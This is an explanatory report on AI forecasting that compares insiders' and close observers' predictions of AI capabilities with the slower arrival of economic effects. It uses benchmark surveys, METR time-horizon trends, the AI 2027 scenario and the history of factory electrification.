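# Why insiders may forecast AI capabilities well and AI's social impact badly

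## What does it mean to be right about capabilities and wrong about their effects?

People often confuse forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do with forecasts of how those abilities will change the world. A common claim is that the people who build the most advanced systems predict capabilities well and effects badly, and that when they get the effects wrong, they usually expect change too soon.

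Radiology is an example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Google, said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and concluded that "people should stop training radiologists now". In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares that remark with projections that radiology will grow for decades. This growth does not seem to depend on any identified skill at which radiologists still beat AI. Hinton inferred a forecast about jobs from a forecast about software, but the jobs forecast can be wrong even if the software forecast is right.

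In this report, an *insider* is anyone who works at a company building frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), whether as a leader, researcher or other staff member. Hinton in 2016 counts as an insider. A *close observer* follows frontier AI closely from outside those companies, for example as an AI safety researcher or specialist forecaster. Close observers often share insiders' expectations, but they usually can't see unreleased models and aren't paid by the companies, so a finding about one group may not hold for the other.

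A *capability* is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. *Social impact* is a change in work, output, institutions or public life caused by people using AI. A model that passes the bar exam has shown a capability. If law firms hired fewer junior lawyers because of such models, that would be a social impact. The difference is easy to underrate. As Narayanan points out, lawyers don't spend all day answering bar exam questions.

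### From the lab to the statistics

Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, uses the legal example to explain the distinction that Narayanan and his coauthor Sayash Kapoor make between invention, innovation and diffusion. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and law firms widely adopting the tool is diffusion. For scoring forecasts, it helps to divide this process further, into six steps, because different things delay each one.

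A capability first appears inside the company that trained the model, for example when the model answers hard legal questions correctly on an internal test. Outsiders may not hear of this for some time. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that a company can keep a system internal for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons.

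Someone then has to turn the capability into a product. A model that is right nine times in ten does well on a test, but a lawyer who cannot tell which answer is wrong has to check all ten. Kapoor and Narayanan have therefore proposed that developers measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Developers also have to learn what buyers want, which may have little to do with the capability. In Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), the economist Shane Greenstein describes VideaHealth, whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists did not mind the help, but they bought the software for its coloured overlay on the X-ray, which they could show to reluctant patients to persuade them to have the filling.

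The third step is *adoption*, the first use of a technology by a person or organisation. The Digitopoly column lists mundane obstacles: procurement, compatibility checks, training, and quiet resistance from people with settled routines. Adoption is also hard to measure. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) reports that estimates of how many firms have adopted AI vary widely, partly because researchers define and measure adoption differently. In one of the paper's cases, the consulting firm KPMG uses an outside provider's assistant that its competitors can also buy, which is hard to classify as adoption, innovation or something in between. A forecast that "half of firms will use AI by 2027" could come out true or false depending on which survey is used to judge it.

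Adoption can mean only that someone tried a tool once, so regular use is a fourth step. In early figures for generative AI that Narayanan cites, about 40% of American adults used it, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. People need time to learn what a tool is good for. Organisations also give up partway. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a paper on AI in large companies, draws on the sociologist Everett Rogers, who described adoption as a sequence of knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. Most failures come during implementation and confirmation, after the organisation has decided to adopt the technology.

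Fifth, people reorganise work around the tool. This is part of *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through an economy, which also includes how intensively people use it. Reorganising matters because of *bottlenecks*, the steps that AI does not speed up and that therefore limit the whole process. Suppose a legal memo takes one day of research and three days waiting for a partner's review. An AI system that does the research in a minute cuts the total from four days to about three, and no further improvement in the AI's research will cut it below three. To shorten it further, the firm has to change how it reviews memos, and perhaps how it bills for them. Some such changes also need new laws or professional norms, which no single firm controls.

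The last stage is an effect visible in statistics, which has to be big enough to stand out from everything else that moves employment or output. Narayanan uses the work-hours figures above to estimate a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That range follows if AI makes those hours about a quarter more productive. A gain of a quarter is large for the individual worker, but the low end of the range would be very hard to detect in national accounts.

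The *lag* is the time between a capability's arrival and a stated effect. The effect has to be stated because the same capability can take weeks to be first adopted and decades to change productivity. Many apparent disagreements about AI disappear once the effect is stated. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030, and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the effect on labour may come years after the capability.

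The steps also need different measures. Narayanan matches capabilities with benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), products with uplift studies (which compare people working with and without the tool), early adoption with surveys, and later adaptation with economic indicators. Someone who spends all day on benchmarks is tracking only the first of these steps.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if the forecaster has said what would count as the event, and by when. The simplest score is the size of the error, or how far the forecast was from the outcome. *Signed error*, the forecast minus the outcome, also shows whether the forecast was too high or too low.

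An insider might predict that AI will be able to do a junior lawyer's research in 2027 and that there will be a measurable fall in junior legal jobs in 2028. If the capability arrives in 2027 but the fall in jobs comes in 2034, the insider was right about when the capability would arrive but six years too early about its effect.

A forecaster who expects change too soon has a negative error when predicting dates but a positive error when predicting amounts. For example, someone who expects 30% of law firms to use a tool by a given date, when only 20% do, has an error of +10 percentage points. Anyone who mixes the two kinds of error can easily get the direction of a bias backwards.

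The date of an effect is the date of the capability plus the lag, so the error on the effect is the error on the capability plus the error on the lag. The insider expected a lag of one year and it was actually seven, so the whole error comes from the lag. Two other imaginary forecasters, facing the same outcomes, show why it is useful to separate the two errors.

| Forecaster | Capability forecast | Effect forecast | Capability error | Lag error | Effect error |
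|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 2027 | 2028 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Sceptic about AI progress | 2033 | 2034 | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| Economist | 2027 | 2036 | 0 | +2 | +2 |

The sceptic predicted the date of the job losses correctly but deserves little credit, because two errors cancelled out. The sceptic expected the capability six years too late, and expected law firms to respond to it six years faster than they did. A *conditional forecast*, a forecast of one event on the assumption that another has happened, would have exposed this. Asked when jobs would fall if the capability arrived in 2027, the sceptic would have said 2028, the same as the insider. The economist, the only one of the three who understood how law firms change, would still have said 2036.

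Careful forecasters give probabilities instead of single dates, and their forecasts are judged by calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, over many forecasts, the events to which they assign a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A single outcome is weak evidence of calibration, because an insider who gave a 60% chance of the fall in jobs by 2028 also gave a 40% chance that it would not come by then. But if an insider assigns 60% to fifty such effects and only ten arrive on time, the forecasts are poorly calibrated.

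None of this works before the deadline. In December 2026, nobody can mark a forecast that AI will transform legal work by 2030 as wrong, however unlikely it looks. The wait also distorts the record, because a forecast that was too slow is known to be wrong as soon as the event happens, while one that was too fast can't be marked wrong until its date has passed. Even then, only the minimum size of the error is known. At the end of 2031, we can tell that the insider in the example was at least three years early, but not that the final figure will be six. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and it is worst for the long-range forecasts of social change that people most want to check.

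### A weak claim and a strong one

The weaker version of the claim that insiders are worse at forecasting impact is that their forecasts of social impact are less accurate than their forecasts of capability. This would be unsurprising, since impact depends on the capability and on everything that happens after it arrives. Lower accuracy also doesn't imply that the errors lean in one direction. If one insider's forecast is six years too early and another's is six years too late, their average absolute error is six years, but their average signed error is zero. Together they are inaccurate but unbiased, so a listener would not know which way to adjust their forecasts.

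The strong version of the claim is that insiders tend to predict AI's impact too early, and do so more than outsiders. If that is true, a listener can correct for it by assuming that an economic change will come later than an insider predicts.

The strong version of the claim requires three things. Insiders' capability forecasts have to be good, because otherwise their errors about impact may only result from errors about the technology. Their errors about impact have to lean in one direction across enough separate questions that a single surprise can't explain the pattern. A comparison group also has to make better forecasts on the same questions at the same time. If economists and lab researchers all predict changes in legal jobs six years too early, the errors come from the difficulty of the subject, not from working in a lab.

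The comparison group could be economists or *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. It could even be a mechanical rule that finds the typical lag for earlier technologies and predicts the same lag for AI. Those technologies would be the rule's *reference class*, the set of past cases used to judge how likely or how fast something is. Forecasters who expect slower change are not necessarily more accurate. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Ridley quotes this in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* as a warning to people who grow sceptical just before a technology takes off.

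### Where the idea comes from

Matt Ridley, a science writer, quotes Krugman in a column on Amara's law, the oldest form of the claim. The law is that a new technology changes less than people expect in the short run and more in the long run. Roy Amara was a researcher at the Stanford Research Institute and later head of the Institute for the Future, a think tank. Nobody seems to have found the first time he said it. Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984, told Ridley that it is probably buried in a report from the 1960s or 1970s and that vaguer versions go back to the early 1900s. He also said that Amara thought of it as an observation and was uneasy at having a law named after him. People often credit the saying to others, including Arthur C. Clarke. Farnam Street's *Gates' Law* discusses a version attributed to Bill Gates, about what people can achieve in one year and in ten.

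Greenstein argues in the Digitopoly column that both halves of the saying describe the same mistake by the same people, technologists who attend to the technology and neglect the economic system it enters. Early on they miss the friction, and later they miss how changes build on one another once firms have got past it. Only the first half, about expecting too much in the short run, matches the strong version of the claim about insiders. If the second half is also right, an insider in 2026 could expect too much by 2028 and too little by 2046, so the forecast errors at those two dates would have opposite signs.

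The saying also cannot be scored as it stands, because the length of the short run is undefined. Ridley did specify periods, guessing that people expect too much of an innovation over the first ten years, too little over the first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen.

The version now common among people who follow AI comes from Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) wrote that models keep getting more impressive at the rate people who expect human-level AI soon (those with "short timelines") predict, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". He gave himself as an example, saying that if he had been shown Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work.

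Patel attributes this to the models still lacking abilities that most jobs require, above all learning on the job. He calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope". He describes a dinner at which a biologist mentioned having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train a model for. Patel answers that human workers are valuable precisely because nobody has to build a training process for each small part of their job and each lab's way of preparing slides.

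If Patel is right, some of what looks like a misjudged lag is a misjudged capability that the tests were too narrow to reveal. In the example above, the zero in the insider's capability column would be an artefact of the test, and the lag would look long only because the ability law firms needed arrived years after 2027. This is a difficulty for the claim, and the only protection is to fix the test in advance and stick to it. Patel's remark also has at least one exception. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, thought that a scored 2025 survey of forecasters largely supported the remark, except that AI companies' revenue had grown much faster than the forecasters expected.

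## How well have people close to AI development forecast its capabilities?

The strong version of the claim holds only if insiders forecast capabilities well, and there is little evidence that they do. Lab staff rarely publish forecasts precise enough to score, and most of the ones they have published are for dates that haven't arrived yet. Most scored forecasts come from academic experts and close observers. They predicted results on familiar tests fairly well one year ahead, and when they were wrong, they more often underestimated progress than overestimated it.

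### Experts and superforecasters, 2022 to 2025

The best-documented comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

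By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. In four of them, AI had advanced faster than most participants expected. Three were about scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025. On average, experts had given these four outcomes a probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups gave the QuALITY result the highest probability, 43.5% for experts and 20.1% for superforecasters. Experts gave the Olympiad result 8.6% and superforecasters gave it 2.3%.

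These underestimates of progress were also large errors. Forecasters rarely become famous for underestimating a technology the way Hinton did for overestimating one in his remark about radiologists, but someone who planned around a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold was badly prepared for 2025.

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, but this only weakly supports the idea that closeness to a field helps, because the four outcomes all depended on the rapid improvement of language models and so are closer to one surprise than to four. The AI experts may have known something, but the tournament's climate questions suggest another possible explanation, that experts tend to be optimistic about technology and AI happened to progress quickly. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50. It cost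 $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters in both did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that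 didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' estimates of long-term risks, so it gave little indication of whose view of the coming decades to trust.

### One year of benchmark forecasts

The 2025 AI Digest survey is a better test of close observers. The AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so few groups outside the labs would have been more inclined to predict fast progress.

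About half of the survey asked for the best score any AI system would reach on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3. The table shows the updated starting score in brackets where the announcement changed it.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
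| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |

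These are good year-ahead forecasts for a quantity that changes quickly. The starting score on OSWorld was 24.5%, and the median respondent correctly expected it to more than double. Epoch AI first recorded a result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the error; the forecast was too low in both cases. Four of the five errors are negative, meaning AI did better than the median forecast.

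Respondents' worst forecast was for Cybench, where they expected a gain of 27 points and the models gained 47. Epoch AI guesses at two reasons, based on the few dozen people who explained their answers. Some respondents called the benchmark hard and didn't extend its existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench might also be good at cyberattacks, and that would invite scrutiny. This second group misjudged how companies would behave, which made their capability forecasts wrong.

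The respondents' overall median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but this overstates their accuracy because it combined two groups with opposite errors. Before the o3 announcement, the median forecast was about 30% too low. Afterwards it was about 10% too high, because people took a sudden jump in scores as a sign of more jumps to come.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, about 86% of these ranges contained it, so respondents were slightly underconfident. The figure was 76.5% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench, but only 58% for AI companies' revenue.

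People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Their mean score on the AI questions was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for people with longer timelines (higher is better). Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and the difference between the groups was well within what chance could produce. We also can't tell from a good year of benchmark forecasting whose date for human-level AI is right. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a forecaster who expected it around 2031, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. Their crucial disagreement is about how much a benchmark score shows about progress towards human-level AI.

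### The time-horizon trend

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has a measure of AI capability that stays useful for longer than any single benchmark. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, run AI models on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, which they call its time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

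METR (2026) wrote in January that, in its original data, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. They found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Extending the seven-month trend from March 2025 would have given about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of the true figure. The comparison is rough because METR has since added harder tasks, but simple extrapolation was clearly too low.

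Close observers have predicted both faster and slower progress than this trend. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. Instead, the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, faster than before but without the large jump those arguments had suggested.

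Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, made the opposite correction. In January 2026, her median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Less than two months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. Her new guess was over 100 hours. With a few weeks of the year left, METR's published figure is far closer to her January forecast. It would be unfair to score her strictly, because the tasks have changed and she doubted at the time that METR could build tasks long enough to measure a horizon of over 100 hours. But her revision resembles those of the people who raised their FrontierMath forecasts too far after o3.

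In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The human times are uncertain partly because long tasks are expensive to time. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest.

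Some doublings of the time horizon may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take humans with how difficult they were for 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecaster who looks only at the multiplier would treat both tenfold increases as the same amount of progress.

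METR's tasks also leave out some kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies to calculate that estimates extrapolated from METR's data, at an 80% success rate, are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. The internal tasks differ from METR's, so this doesn't refute METR's measurements, but it does weaken the case for reading a 27-hour horizon as the ability to take over any 27-hour job. Patel raised the same difficulty about dots on a slide.

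### The "AI 2027" scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, but he and his coauthors wrote the scenario as outsiders. They called 2027 their single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave a 50% chance of this happening, were somewhat later. Much of the press coverage missed this difference.

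The AI 2027 scenario includes enough numerical predictions to be graded. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the quantitative measures had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the progress the scenario expected in six months would take about nine. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate had risen to about 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, such as the prediction that AI agents would impress people in 2025 but remain unreliable and struggle to get widespread use.

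Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, so they had to choose how to combine the results. They averaged within categories first and then across them, which gave a less favorable figure than counting each prediction equally. Equal counting would have produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and they thought that gave the subject too much weight. Time horizons were harder to grade. Progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 model, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve in their published graph, which contained an error. They missed more clearly on software engineering, where they had predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 and the best model scored 74.5%. The AI Digest respondents also overestimated progress on that benchmark.

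These errors are small by the standards of technology forecasting, and they tend to come from expecting too much too soon, the reverse of the tournament in 2022. The forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) have moved much more. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists its authors' past medians for AGI, which they define as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all mental work.

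| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In 2021, Lifland discounted short AGI timelines because people who work on AI and AI safety lean towards them. A year later he admitted that he, like most forecasters, had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and he moved his median forecast a decade earlier. By April 2025 he had moved it earlier by another 19 years. His AGI forecasts can't be scored because AGI has no known arrival date, but the benchmark results counted against his decision to discount the views of people close to the technology.

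Both men moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also relied less on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

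On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they meant AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028.

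Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had unusual access to the company and estimated that it was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though they would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

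If METR is right, some of the closest observers of AI greatly underestimated current progress, even though they expected it to be rapid and had built a model of exactly this process. The information that corrected them came from inside a lab. Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. This is probably the best case for an insider advantage in capability forecasting, since insiders can see what is happening months before anyone else can measure it. There is only a short record of whether they use that advantage to make better forecasts.

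### Forecasts by insiders

OpenAI has the clearest success. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI systems that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

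The prediction was specific, and the company met it on time. But OpenAI set the target, worked towards it, chose the measurements and judged the result, and Fortune (2026) attributed the achievement to the company's own metrics. A forecast about one's own product is partly a plan, because an insider can add staff, cut features or choose a generous definition of "finished" to meet it. OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and judge the results. The company has yet to meet its harder goal for March 2028.

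Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the boldest dated forecast by the head of a major lab. In March 2025 the company cited an essay by Amodei when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, work on its own for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

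In late 2025, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by an analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a test of Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. Under this test, powerful AI should be able to do virtually all of three kinds of work: AI research and development, the remote part of scientific research at a given company, and remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. The analyst gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true, mainly because it required progress far above METR's trend. Anthropic never gave a probability, and its phrase "we expect" could mean anything from fairly likely to nearly certain. The analyst assumed 50%, in which case one failure would be only modest evidence against Amodei's judgement.

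In December 2026 Amodei's forecast is still open, and it looks more likely to be right than it did a year ago. Redwood Research thought the trend implied a time horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, and METR has now measured up to 27 hours. But the methods in the November update by Lifland and colleagues give dates for a superhuman AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028, mostly after the July deadline. If those later dates are right, Amodei's forecast will have been too early by perhaps a few months to a year.

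Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. An analyst at Redwood Research concluded that this hadn't come true, though deciding what to count was complicated. The forecast is only partly about capability, since how much code AI writes also depends on how many programmers use it.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has held to one forecast for much longer. In a blog post at the end of 2011, when DeepMind was a small start-up, he kept his existing forecast for human-level AI, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean. In 2023 he told Patel that he still gave it about a 50% chance by 2028. Nobody can score this forecast yet, and much will depend on what counts as human-level. But it already deserves some credit, because most AI researchers in 2011 would have thought it extreme, and in late 2026 serious forecasters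 are arguing about whether it is off by a year or two. Legg's steady forecast also compares well with Kokotajlo's, which started at 2070 in 2018, reached 2027 in the year he joined OpenAI, and has moved back and forth since.

Legg alone is a poor basis for judging insiders, because people remember a forecast from 2011 only if it looks good later. Herbert Simon was as close to the AI of his time as anyone. He had helped write the Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years for a computer to beat the champion, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they could do very little of it, and companies were buying "expert systems"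 that followed hand-written rules in narrow fields such as configuring computer orders.

Simon is an insider only by analogy, because he worked at a university and frontier AI companies didn't exist. He also had less evidence than later forecasters. The good forecasts of 2025 mostly extended a long run of benchmark scores by a year, and no such run existed in 1965. His twenty-year forecast is more like Legg's than like OpenAI's promise of an intern in eleven months.

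Simon's forecasts also run against the usual claim that insiders predict capabilities well and social impact badly. Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, expected machines to gain new abilities far sooner than they did. He was much more accurate about employment when, in 1966, he dismissed the fear that automation would put people out of work as a "bogeyman".

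## How long did earlier technologies take to change the economy, and is AI a fair comparison?

Economists who compare AI with earlier technologies usually start with the electric motor. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, compared it with the computer in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer" and returned to the comparison in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000).

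### The electric motor

Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881, and American factories probably began driving machinery with electricity two years later. Until then, most factories ran on one large steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

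The first factories to go electric kept all of this. Their owners replaced the steam engine with a motor that turned the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill gained cheap power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed upstairs. Factories later adopted "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines, and then "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor.

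Unit drive mattered because it removed the shafts, which had determined the shape of the building. Walls no longer had to support heavy overhead equipment. Owners could build on one storey, arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, and close one section for changes while the rest kept running. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999), these gains went well beyond the energy savings.

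The table combines the motor shares given by David and by David and Wright with the productivity figures in Devine.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | About 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

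Output per hour rose by 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72% in the ten years after. Output per unit of capital halved over forty years before it recovered. Electrification may have made this decline worse for a while, because factories with group drive often added motors without removing the old equipment. Total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so no single product, such as the car, can explain it.

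Factory owners had sensible reasons to adopt electricity slowly. Their old buildings still worked, and scrapping them didn't pay. Electricity didn't become much cheaper until about 1914 to 1917. Few people knew how to design the new kind of factory. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's explanation that industry had to build up "a cadre of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers", which it did one building at a time.

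Part of the wait was due to the labour market rather than to electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly industrial wage was 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years before. Higher wages gave owners a reason to reorganise. David and Wright think the 1920s were extraordinary because higher wages and electrification came together. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's 1990 article, gives his estimate that the growth of electric motor capacity accounted statistically for about half of the acceleration. With a different immigration policy, the forty years from Edison's power stations to the boom might have been thirty or fifty.

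### Computers and Solow's remark

David wrote his article to explain a puzzle about computers. Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, had written in a 1987 book review, *We'd Better Watch Out*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He made the remark in passing, though people usually quote it as a finding. In the book under review, Stephen Cohen and John Zysman had announced a revolution in manufacturing, but said they didn't need to show any break in productivity growth because that would depend on how effectively firms used the technology. Solow called this a "cop-out".

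Solow was right that nobody can test a forecast of a revolution that needn't show up in the statistics. But the excuse he mocked is roughly the explanation Paul David gave three years later, which held up fairly well. American labour productivity grew by only 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, far below its post-war pace, but by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004.

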